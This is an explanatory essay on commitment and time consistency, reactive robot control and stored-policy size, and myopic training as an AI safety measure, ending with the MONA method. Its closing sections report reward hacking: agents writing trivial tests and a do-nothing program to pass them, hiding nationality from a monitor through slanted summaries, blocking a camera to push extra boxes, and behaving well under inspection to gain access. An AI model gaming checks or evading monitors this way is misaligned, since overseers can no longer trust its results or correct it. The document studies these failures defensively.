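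In *Comments 'Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy'*, the economist John Taylor doubts both the mechanism and its use as an explanation of real inflation. He observes that a committee whose members change every period has no lasting reputation to lose. He adds that societies often keep to the better rule. Letting everyone copy an existing invention would be efficient, yet legislators do not repeal the patent laws every year, because that would stop future inventions. Taylor finds it hard to understand why people who can see the problem with patents would not adopt zero inflation in a world like Barro and Gordon's. This is a good objection to the model as history, but it does not weaken the reason for having a rule.

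### Whether it is rational to keep to the rule

Strotz opened his paper with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. Because the ropes leave him no choice, there is no need to ask whether it would be rational for him to resist, a question that is harder when he is not tied up.

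In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks the intention, and the money arrives in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. The contract forbids binding oneself through hypnosis or outside incentives, such as hiring a killer to punish a failure to drink. By the afternoon, the person will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act itself, so someone who foresees this cannot form the intention, however much money it would bring.

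The scanner plays the same role here as the public's expectations in the inflation model. The best outcome, the money without the illness, corresponds to surprise inflation and is impossible if the prediction is accurate. The money with the illness corresponds to the rule that people believe. An agent that always does what is best at the time gets neither of these outcomes.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can get the million by what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent needs no external constraint to keep to its plan. It carries the plan out because it adopted it, even though it would choose differently if it looked only at the options still open.

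The objection is that the money is already in the bank by the afternoon, so drinking the toxin only makes the agent ill. Strotz had already written that obeying a plan merely because it was once optimal "is not rational" if it is no longer the best one, though he saw nothing irrational in binding oneself to a plan beforehand.

McClennen answers by comparing whole courses of action. The resolute agent ends up a million dollars richer after a day of illness, while the agent that reconsiders stays healthy but gains no money. Both would rather have the first result, so the resolute agent does better by a standard that both accept. David Gauthier, who defended a similar view, added that an agent should carry out a plan only while doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, but carrying out a plan that has turned out disastrously does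 not.

A critic can accept all of this and still say that it shows only that being disposed to drink the toxin is useful. Drinking it may still be a mistake, just as an outburst of rage can be foolish even when a reputation for rage is useful. Kavka thought that an agent in such a case cannot act rationally, intend rationally and hold correct beliefs all at once. The critic seems to be right that a useful disposition does not by itself justify each act that follows from it. But this matters less to someone designing an agent than to someone deciding whether to drink. The designer chooses the disposition, and its long-run results are a reason to choose it, provided that others can tell the agent has it.

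The case for resolution is weaker for the agent choosing between 10 and 15. In the toxin puzzle, the agent would at every moment rather have both the million and the illness than neither, so its earlier and later selves both want the result that resolution brings. By contrast, the agent that halves everything prefers the 10 on day 5, so keeping to the plan puts its earlier preferences ahead of its present ones. Strotz compared such a person to a family in which the oldest brother controls the estate each year and then dies, leaving it to the next. It is not obvious that the first brother's wishes should prevail.

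### Plans or single acts

Resolute choice assumes that an agent may judge a whole plan, not only the next act. The philosopher John Pollock defended this assumption on other grounds. *Against Optimality* describes an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. Carrying both loads together may have the highest expected value of any single trip, even though it risks breaking the springs, but two separate trips would be better still. An agent that compares single acts will miss this option, because taking the gold alone is worthwhile only as part of a plan to come back for the silver. Pollock concludes that rational choice applies to plans, and that acts are rational because they belong to a well-chosen plan.

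An agent that uses the Bellman equation avoids this mistake because it counts the second trip when it values the first. This works only if the agent will make the second trip, which a time-inconsistent agent cannot rely on. Pollock's example therefore counts against judging acts by their isolated results, but it does not show that an agent should stick to a plan after a better one has appeared.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to handle step by step. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back permanently. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every move seems worth making. At the top he would be in agony and would gladly return all the money to be at 0. His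 preferences are circular, so no consistent set of values can satisfy a Bellman equation. He could avoid the agony by planning to stop at a moderate setting and keeping to the plan even when one more step looks harmless.

Pollock also argued that an agent cannot simply choose the plan with the highest expected value. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is slightly better. The plan "deliver to the second office, then recharge the battery" may have a higher value than "deliver to the first office" because it includes a useful extra errand. Adding the same errand to the other plan reverses the order again. In a large world there is always another errand to add, so Pollock proposed that agents adopt small local plans and judge them alongside the plans they already have. He also expected agents to revise their plans. If a planetary rover discovers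 that sand of a certain colour is loose and powdery, for example, it has to give up routes that it had good reason to choose earlier.

### What a fixed rule costs

The agent that halves everything could lock itself into waiting for the 15. Suppose it then learns on day 4 that there is only an even chance that the payer can pay on day 6. The 15 is now worth 7.5 on average before any discounting, so taking the 10 is better even by the weights the agent used when it locked itself in. A simple lock prevents the agent from acting on this news as well as from giving in to temptation. Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often. People will also pay to keep their options open.

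A small change to the inflation model lets us compare the two losses. Suppose the ideal inflation rate varies unpredictably around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the government sees its present value before acting. A rigid rule of zero inflation then has an average loss of aσ²/2. A government that chooses afresh adjusts to every change but still sets inflation b/a above the ideal rate, for a loss of b²/(2a). The rigid rule is better when σ is less than b/a, which is 4 percentage points in the example, and discretion is better when σ is greater. A rule that specifies the right inflation rate for every circumstance would beat both, if its makers could foresee the circumstances and the public could check that the government was following it.

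Such a conditional rule is a policy in the full sense, and in a way discretion is too. In an earlier paper, Barro and Gordon describe discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about what the government will do later. Anyone who knows a and b can write discretion down as "set inflation at b/a" and predict the government perfectly. Advocates of rules want a commitment that the government cannot reopen. An engineer may prefer a stored policy for different reasons, such as speed.

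Kydland and Prescott propose predicting how an economy would perform under several rules and then choosing one with "good operating characteristics". Such a rule is based on a long-run comparison, but other rules arise without one, like the dung beetle's nest-plugging routine. Kydland and Prescott thought this would happen to governments too, and that officials who do not fully understand the economy and pick whatever seems best each year would probably settle into a policy with needless inflation. A country might then have 4 per cent inflation for decades, as if following a rule, although nobody had ever compared it with zero.

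## The case for reactive agents, and how large a stored policy must be

A fixed rule that nobody has compared with alternatives may be poor, but some fixed rules are optimal. Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it discounts future rewards at a constant rate. Some fixed table with one action per state then achieves the highest possible value from every state. An agent cannot improve on this table by remembering its past, changing its behaviour over time, choosing at random or replanning at each step.

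### Why a fixed table can be optimal

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which takes the maximum over the actions in each state. At least one action achieves this maximum, and the designer writes one such action into the table. The value of following the table from any state is the expected reward of the listed action plus the discounted value of following the table from the next state. The optimal values satisfy the same equations, because every listed action achieves the maximum. With γ below 1, these equations have only one solution, so the table's values are optimal.

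In the field example at γ = 0.9, this procedure produces the two-line policy "if empty, plant; if planted, harvest". An agent following this policy takes the early loss without looking ahead. At γ = 0.5, the procedure produces "if empty, gather; if planted, harvest". The two tables are the same size and the agent uses them in the same way, so they differ only in the horizon of the calculation that produced them.

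The result fails if the agent cannot see the whole state. Suppose the crop grows underground, so a planted field looks empty, and the agent can gather, plant or dig at any step. Digging yields 2 if there is a crop and otherwise nothing, gathering yields nothing once the field is planted, planting always yields −3, and a planted field stays planted. A rule based only on what the agent sees must take the same action at every step, or choose among actions with the same odds each time. At γ = 0.9 the best such rule is to gather for ever, which is worth 10. An agent that remembers whether it has planted can plant once and then dig for ever, which is worth 15.

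Robots often have this problem. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes sonar pulses that bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the wall disappears from the readings. It would help the robot to remember that there was a wall a moment ago. In the field one remembered fact is enough, but in general the agent may have to track how probable each hidden state is. There are infinitely many possible sets of probabilities, so a finite table may not be enough.

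With a fixed deadline and no discounting, the agent needs a clock because the best action in an empty field depends on how many steps remain. If a flood clears the field with three steps left, the agent should gather, even though planting was the best action when the field was empty earlier. The table then needs an entry for each combination of state and steps left, so a ten-step task in the field needs 20 entries instead of 2.

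None of this limits the size of the table. A table for two states is easy to write down, but a robot in an office can meet more situations than anyone could list. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether stored policies could work at that scale.

### Robots without a central plan

According to Gat, most robot builders of the early 1980s designed robots to turn sensor readings into a model of the world, use the model to make a plan, and then carry out the plan. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. One unexpected outcome could also leave the robot performing the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls a common result "running researcher syndrome", in which people have to chase a robot to press its emergency stop.

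The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots with no planner and no central model. Brooks (1990) argues in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with nearer obstacles pushing harder, and added the pushes together to get a direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot when something was right in front of it. The second layer generated a random heading about every ten seconds, added it to the pushes, and replaced the lowest layer's direction with the result. The third layer looked for distant places and replaced the random heading with one towards them. The pushes were still added to this heading,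 so Allen swerved around obstacles on the way, and the third layer used measurements from the wheels to correct its course. Brooks could test each layer before adding the next.

Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its modules sent each other no messages. One module used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with it. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would grasp it and pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself. An observer can predict much of this by supposing that Herbert wants cans, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. But Brooks built Herbert from behaviours that were not individually directed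 at any goal.

This design has a clear advantage when the world changes quickly. Herbert had no expectations about what would happen next, so a surprise could not invalidate them. But Gat reports that Herbert was very unreliable, that it was never recorded completing a can retrieval without a fault, and that no later robot of the same design matched its abilities. He also cites two engineers, Hartley and Pipitone, who found that upper layers interfered with lower ones, so a small change to a low layer could require redesigning the whole controller. They also found that very similar states of the world could call for different actions depending on the context. This is again the problem of hidden state, which sensing more often does not solve.

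Brooks allowed some memory. His robot Toto built a map in which each landmark was a small program linked to its neighbours. When someone chose a destination by pressing a button, activation spread from the destination through the links and guided the robot there. Brooks emphasises that no part of Toto held a complete route. Still, spreading activation backwards from a goal while the robot is moving performs part of a planner's function, so Toto is less purely reactive than Allen.

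### Pengi, universal plans and teleo-reactive programs

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) agreed that people often make plans but held that everyday activity depends mostly on moment-to-moment improvisation. Their program Pengi played the video game Pengo. According to Spector's *Situated Activity*, bees in the game chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and both the penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide. Agre and Chapman report that Pengi's play looked planned even though the program had no explicit model of its world.

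Marcel Schoppers took a different approach, which he called universal planning. A universal plan gives an action for every possible situation, so it is a policy in the sense used here. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. A robot following a single sequence of steps fails as soon as the baby interferes, but one with a universal plan looks up what to do in the new situation. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes these plans as stored reactions that save time when the agent acts but take up more space.

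The clearest account of how such an agent selects an action comes from Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action. The agent checks the conditions continuously from the top and performs the action next to the first one that is true. It continues that action only while the condition remains the first true one. Nilsson's program for driving a robot to a chosen place has three rules:

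1. If the robot is at the goal, do nothing.
2. If the robot is facing the goal, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

Suppose the robot faces east and the goal is due north. The first two conditions are false, so the robot rotates. When it faces north, the second condition becomes true, and the robot stops rotating and moves forward. If someone pushes the robot sideways or moves the goal, the robot no longer faces the goal, so it rotates until it does and then moves forward again. When it arrives, the first condition becomes true and it stops.

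The programmer predicted, when writing the list, that moving forward would bring the robot closer to the goal, so the robot never has to. Nilsson recommends working backwards from the goal, so that each action normally brings about a condition higher on the list, much as the makers of a chess endgame table work backwards from checkmate. If the list has this property and at least one condition is always true, the robot will reach its goal as long as its sensors and actions work properly. Occasional errors only delay it. Rules can also call other lists of rules, and another of Nilsson's programs steers around an obstacle by choosing a point to one side and driving there first.

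Nilsson and his colleagues used such programs to make a real robot follow walls and corridors. The robot kept going despite large sensor errors, people walking past and deliberate attempts to confuse it. This robustness made debugging harder, because a faulty program often worked fairly well until someone used it as part of a larger one. The method also wastes computation, since the robot keeps checking conditions irrelevant to its present situation. Nilsson thought the method was worth these drawbacks for the middle level of robot control, and suggested adding conditions that refer to an internal clock for tasks that depend on time.

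### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that universal plans are usually too large to store. If an agent has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, or 1,048,576 with 20 sensors. If the plan only has to determine whether to act, each situation has two possible answers, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans.

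Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store a plan. A circuit consists of gates, each with two inputs and one output, and there are 16 types of gate. With g gates and a output signals, there are at most

16ᵍ (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

different circuits, because the designer chooses a type for each gate and a source for each of the 2g + a connections. There cannot be fewer circuits than plans if every plan is to have one. Ginsberg concludes that a typical plan needs a number of gates on the order of 2ⁿ. Solving his formula for a single yes-or-no output gives a somewhat lower number, about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, but with 40 sensors it is already about 15 billion. Each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit.

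Ginsberg's argument is about typical plans, including those that assign actions to situations with no pattern at all. He admits that it would also seem to make planning programs impossible, since a computer is itself a collection of gates. He thinks planning can work because people manage to figure out what to do in a fairly predictable world. But a predictable world may also allow a compact policy, so Ginsberg needs a further reason to think useful policies are as irregular as typical ones.

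He tried to supply that reason with examples. If the baby keeps moving a person's blocks, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice depends on many details, such as whose baby it is. In chess, two almost identical positions may have completely different best moves. The chess example is less convincing now that researchers have trained neural networks to play strong chess without a search program, whatever those networks compute internally.

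Ginsberg accepted planning in advance for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and he agreed that approximate universal plans suit tasks such as walking or playing a video game, where speed matters most. But he objected that an agent with such a plan cannot improve its choice by thinking longer, an ability he took to be the mark of cognitive behaviour.

### Replies from structure

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's counting argument would also prove vision and business data processing impossible. The number of possible pixel arrays or sets of records is enormous, but useful programs exploit the structure of their tasks. Chapman chose one of Ginsberg's examples, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Ginsberg had pointed out that a universal plan for this task would need an action for each of more than 9! (362,880) situations.

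Chapman's program Blockhead copies any stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. A circuit of 152 gates selects its actions and controls a visual system with a few movable markers. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack to be copied and finds another block with the same letter. It moves a marker up from that block to the top of whatever is on it, puts the top block on the table, and repeats this until the block it needs is clear. Then it puts the block in place and moves on to the next letter. It clears every pile of unwanted blocks in the same way, so it doesn't have to distinguish between the many possible piles.

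Blockhead's marker positions are a form of memory, so it can act differently when the scene is the same. For this reason, Chapman denied that Pengi, which has a similar design, was reactive. Blockhead is reactive by the definition used here, because it follows a stored procedure and never compares the possible outcomes of its moves.

The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already objected to an earlier solution by Nilsson because its sensors reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move next. Chapman's markers are much more general than those sensors, and he argues that human vision has similar operations, except for reading letters. But when a policy is small because its sensors do much of the computation, its size is not evidence that the whole agent is small.

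Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, replied that the counting argument assumes sensor readings are independent, when in fact a block cannot be on the table and on another block at once. If only w combinations of readings can occur, an average plan should grow in proportion to w/log w. In a world of N blocks, w is about N^N, yet Schoppers's actual plans grow only as N³. For ten blocks, N^N is ten billion and N³ is one thousand.

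Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. A rule such as "if something is on the block you need, remove it" applies to every block, whereas a table without variables needs a separate entry for each case. He estimates the size of a plan with variables as (w/log w) raised to the power 1/logₚ(p + (b − 1)v), where p is the number of conditions each action requires, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 10, the power is about 0.44. For a million situations, the estimated size is then about 120 instead of 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

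### Small, fast and sure to succeed

Structure makes some stored policies small, but Jonsson and Backstrom proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that it almost certainly cannot always do so. They considered planning problems in which a list of true-or-false facts describes each state, and each action requires some facts and changes others. They called a universal plan small if its storage and working memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, and fast if the time it takes to choose an action has the same kind of limit. They also required the plan to reach the goal from every state where that is possible.

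This last requirement is easy to meet by giving up either small size or speed. One method is to store a table with the first action of a shortest plan for every state. With 60 facts the table can need 2⁶⁰ entries (about 10¹⁸), but the agent can find the right one quickly by checking the facts one at a time. The other method is to store a planner, run it again at every step and perform only the first action of the plan it finds. The program is the same size for every problem and can run in modest memory, but it may take an enormous amount of time.

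| | Stored table | Planner run at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Action chosen | First step of a shortest plan | First step of a shortest plan |
| Storage for 60 facts | Up to about 10¹⁸ entries | A program of fixed size and modest memory |
| Time for each choice | About 60 checks | Can grow exponentially |
| Change of goal | Requires a new table | Requires a new input |

An agent that replans after every action may never reach its goal unless the planner finds a shortest plan each time. In Jonsson and Backstrom's example, the goal is to turn on p, and a second switch, q, is irrelevant. When q is on, a planner that doesn't look for a shortest plan proposes turning q off and then p on. When q is off, it proposes turning q on and then p on. Either plan would work if the agent completed it, but because the agent replans after each action, it turns q on and off forever and never turns on p.

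To prove that the agent cannot have every desired property at once, Jonsson and Backstrom used a hard problem, 3SAT. The task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". They turned this into a planning problem in which the agent sets each variable once and then ticks off the clauses that its choices satisfy. The starting state specifies which clauses are in the list, and the agent reaches the goal when it has ticked them all. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps.

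Suppose that for every n there were a small, fast universal plan that reached the goal whenever that was possible. Anyone could then solve 3SAT by running the plan for at most 8n³ + 2n steps and checking whether it succeeded. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had shown that stored help of this kind would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of problems, and a collapse would mean that the classes stop getting harder after the second level. Most computer scientists believe that each class contains problems too hard for the one before, although nobody has proved it.

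The theorem limits the stored plan however its designer found it, even with unlimited preparation time, and Schoppers's variables do not avoid the limit. It holds even when no action undoes a fact or requires more than two conditions. But it concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out small plans for stacking blocks. Jonsson and Backstrom warn against reading it too negatively. They note that an efficient universal plan exists whenever a planner can find shortest solutions quickly, and they expect universal plans to do well in rapidly changing surroundings.

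Jonsson and Backstrom cite a result by Bart Selman that, even in a world of blocks, no small, fast universal plan can find the shortest sequence of moves for some goals. The result depends on a widely accepted assumption. Blockhead always builds the stack, but it may use extra moves because it puts every unwanted block on the table.

The table and the planner described above would behave identically in every state, so an observer who could not see their workings or measure their speed could not tell them apart. But an engineer could not swap one for the other, because with 60 facts the table would be too large for any robot to carry, and the planner might not finish calculating before the blocks fall. If an agent of limited size responds quickly and well in an enormous variety of situations, either its policy exploits structure in the task or the agent fails in some situations that nobody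 has tested.

### Kirsh on action without concepts

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, asked which activities can rely on perception alone. He presents Brooks as holding that perhaps 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and agrees that control by perception alone can go surprisingly far. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shapes of a gap and a piece determine whether the piece fits, and a correct placement never makes a later one impossible, so a player who looks for the right corners and edges doesn't need to think ahead.

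Kirsh argues that this works only when visible cues are enough to keep the agent out of traps and dead ends. He lists five kinds of activity where they usually are not:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as taking precautions against a future danger
- using advice or a recipe that someone has written from a different point of view
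- solving problems, such as making room in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, such as conversation and music

Someone making tea for guests has to work out how many cups to bring and how to arrange them so that the tray stays stable on the way to the table. They cannot work out either just by looking at the tray.

Kirsh uses "concept" to mean an ability to recognise what different things have in common and to combine it with other such abilities, including in thoughts about situations that do not exist. A robot that recognises a drink can by its red streak has learned nothing that helps it pick up a coffee cup, whereas one that can represent both as graspable containers can apply what it learned from one to the other. Kirsh also considers storing a suitable grip for every combination of shape, weight, hardness and texture, but rejects this because the table would be enormously complex.

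Kirsh's argument is compatible with the theorem about optimal tables. He accepts that an agent may be "pre-tuned to the future", and the rule for planting the empty field is an example. A stored rule can make an agent take precautions if the designer foresaw the danger and the agent can detect when to act. But Kirsh argues that people face too many different situations for anyone to prepare all the answers, and that concepts make it possible to work out new ones. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on the difficulty of imagining any other way, and he does not measure how much of human activity falls into his five groups. He also allows that an agent could have concepts without language-like symbols inside it, so his argument does not show that an agent needs a conventional planning program.

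### Three-layer robots

One way to limit the size of a stored policy is to let it call a planner. Nilsson suggested that one of the actions in a universal plan could be "plan". Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the size problem, but thought that it reduces the universal plan to a compact store of plans the agent already has. Chapman wrote that planning took so much computation, and reactive systems were so short-sighted, that even a combination of the two would be useless.

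Robot builders have combined reactive control with planning. Gat reports that at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at very similar three-layer designs. He attributes the similarity to what each layer has to store. The bottom layer responds to current sensor readings, the middle layer stores information about the past, and the top layer makes predictions.

| Layer | What it stores | What it does | Example from the robot Alfred |
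|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing | Connects sensors directly to motors | Slows down near obstacles and follows walls |
| Sequencer | Memory of past events | Selects the behaviour for the controller to run | Records the turns it makes along a wall |
| Deliberator | Predictions | Carries out slow searches | Matches the turns to a map and plans a route |

The layers run at the same time, so the robot keeps avoiding obstacles while the deliberator works. The controller has to finish each calculation within a short, fixed time. Gat also wants the controller to detect its own failures, because no behaviour works every time on a real robot and the sequencer can respond only to failures reported to it. The controller may keep a little memory, but this should expire quickly so that errors in it cannot last.

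In one event of a 1993 robot contest, the robot Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map of the maze but no information about its starting position. Alfred found a wall and followed it, recording each turn until the sequence matched only one place on the map. It then searched the possible locations for the coffeepot and took the coffee to its destination. Because it had no sensor for coffeepots, someone had to tell it when it was near one. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event. One person had written all the contest-specific code in three days, and the deliberator used only simple exhaustive searches.

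This result counts against Chapman's prediction, though one success in a small maze is weak evidence about harder tasks. The designs also differ over which layer is in charge. In the design Gat worked on, the sequencer calls the deliberator when it needs an answer, while in a related design, 3T, the planner produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. Gat bases the division into three layers on how fast the available programs run relative to how fast the world changes, and does not claim that theory requires exactly three. He notes that with a fast enough planner, or a slow enough world, even the controller could plan.

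## The case for short-sighted agents as a safety measure

Robot builders limit planning because it is slow. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, would limit an agent's horizon even if planning were instant. They worry about agents that give something up now to gain more reward or influence later. An agent might spend a step covering a sensor so that it can collect reward it has not earned, or behave well under inspection so that people trust it with more access. An agent that gives later outcomes no weight has no reason to make either sacrifice.

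A short horizon removes an agent's motive for any plan whose reward comes beyond that horizon, including plans that nobody has imagined. By contrast, a designer who penalises sensor tampering has to think of it first and be able to detect it. A short horizon does not deter misconduct that is rewarded immediately. The argument also applies only to agents that are actually short-sighted, and designers control that indirectly, through training.

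### Myopic training and myopic agents

A training objective is myopic if training credits each action only with its immediate reward. A trained agent is myopic if it gives no weight to later outcomes when choosing actions. Neither guarantees the other. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet can write coherent paragraphs. This shows that myopic training can produce behaviour that is coherent over many steps, but not that the model would accept a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

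Many alignment researchers also call an agent myopic if its objective includes only outcomes within the current episode, however long the episode is. Such an agent can still cover a sensor at step 10 to collect reward at step 500. Limiting the objective to the episode removes only the incentive for plans that benefit the agent after the episode ends, such as misleading its trainers to be free of them later.

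### Foresight supplied from outside

An overseer can get a myopic agent to act well over time by changing its rewards. At γ = 0.9 the empty field is worth 15 and the planted field 20. Suppose the overseer knows this. At each step the overseer adds the discounted worth of the state the agent enters and subtracts the worth of the state it leaves, so the agent receives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and Φ (phi) is the worth that the overseer assigns to a state.

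| Action | Original reward | Discounted worth of next state | Worth of present state | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 1 | 13.5 | 15 | −0.5 |
| Plant | −3 | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Harvest | 2 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that sees one step ahead now compares 0 for planting with −0.5 for gathering, so it plants.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this adjustment, called potential-based reward shaping, in 1999 to help long-horizon agents learn faster. They proved that it never changes which policies are best for such agents. This is because when the agent leaves a state, the overseer takes away whatever was added when the agent entered it, so the whole return changes only by the worth of the starting state. Planting now has a return of 15 − 15 = 0 and constant gathering has a return of 10 − 15 = −5, so the gap is still 5.

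A myopic agent therefore depends on the overseer's opinion, which a long-horizon agent can overrule. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that each harvest yields 1.2, and so values the planted field at 12 and the empty one at 10. The adjusted reward is then −2.2 for planting and 0 for gathering, so the myopic agent gathers for ever and gets 10 when it could have got 15. A long-horizon agent with the same adjusted rewards still plants once it has learned the true yield.

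The same dependence can make the myopic agent safer. Suppose the overseer again has correct values, but a scale now records the food. An agent in the empty field can spend a step bending the scale, for a reward of 0, after which each gathering registers as 5 instead of 1. The overseer knows nothing about scales and still values the field at 15. Bending the scale therefore has an adjusted reward of 0 + 13.5 − 15 = −1.5, so the myopic agent plants as before. The long-horizon agent bends the scale, because 0.9 × 50 = 45 in recorded food is better than 15 from farming. The overseer would not notice the bending by either agent. But if the myopic agent finds the scale already bent, it will gather, because the false reading gives an immediate reward of 5.

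Good advice about a single step may require information about earlier steps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which an agent that maximises its total step rewards also achieves the best final outcome: an action that is worse for the outcome must never score best, or tie for best, on the step rewards. A score based only on the latest observation can break this condition because it ignores earlier evidence. For example, if a crop grows underground, an overseer who sees only bare soil may approve planting it again.

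### How MONA works

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind based on this division of labour. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps that would not produce the reward separately, such as bending the scale and then using it. Training proceeds as follows:

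1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives a reward for that step, which may be zero.
3. An overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task and adds this approval to the reward, without observing what the action leads to.
4. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to this sum alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning differs at the last step, where it also credits the action with later rewards. It looks for the action that maximises r(s, a) + v(s′), where v(s′) is the value of the next state, learned from experience. MONA maximises r(s, a) + A(s, a), where A is the overseer's approval. A programmer can implement MONA by cutting each recorded run into one-step episodes and giving them to a standard learning algorithm.

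Process supervision rewards individual steps, but this is not enough by itself, because trainers often still optimise the total reward, and an early step can then earn credit for setting up a later hack. MONA removes that credit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Because present approval still counts, the agent can still have a reason to impress the overseer.

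With perfect approval, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task. With approval based on an expert's policy, it finds one at least as good as the expert's. Suppose the expert in the field example always gathers but can work out that a planted field would be worth 20. Under the expert's policy, the empty field is worth 10. Planting then scores −3 + 18 = 15 and gathering scores 1 + 9 = 10, so the agent plants, whereas an agent that imitated the expert would always gather.

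### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA in each test, so the methods differed only in how much weight they put on later rewards.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A fixed model rated whether the tests were correct but was not told to check how much they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of these tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

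After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking. When asked to write a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

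The MONA agent avoided trivial tests even though these are also correct, and the reason is not obvious. When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked about this, David Lindner, one of the method's developers, said he thought the rating model probably favoured thorough tests a little, even without instructions to do so. He added that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that removing credit for later rewards prevented the hack when the overseer slightly preferred good work, but not whether it would do so if the overseer were indifferent.

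In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their income and expenses only 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

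Ordinarily trained agents exceeded that limit, although the monitor almost never penalised them. They had learned to make their summaries sound more or less favourable depending on nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it made little difference to their scores. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

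The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. However, the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

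Another experiment tested whether MONA merely keeps agents from discovering the hack. Training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. Blocking the camera earned no immediate reward, and the approval favoured the intended behaviour.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

A MONA agent almost by definition earns less measured reward than an agent trained to maximise it. This helps when the measure is wrong, as in all three environments, but when the measure is right, the agent may miss excellent strategies that the overseer does not understand. For example, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant.

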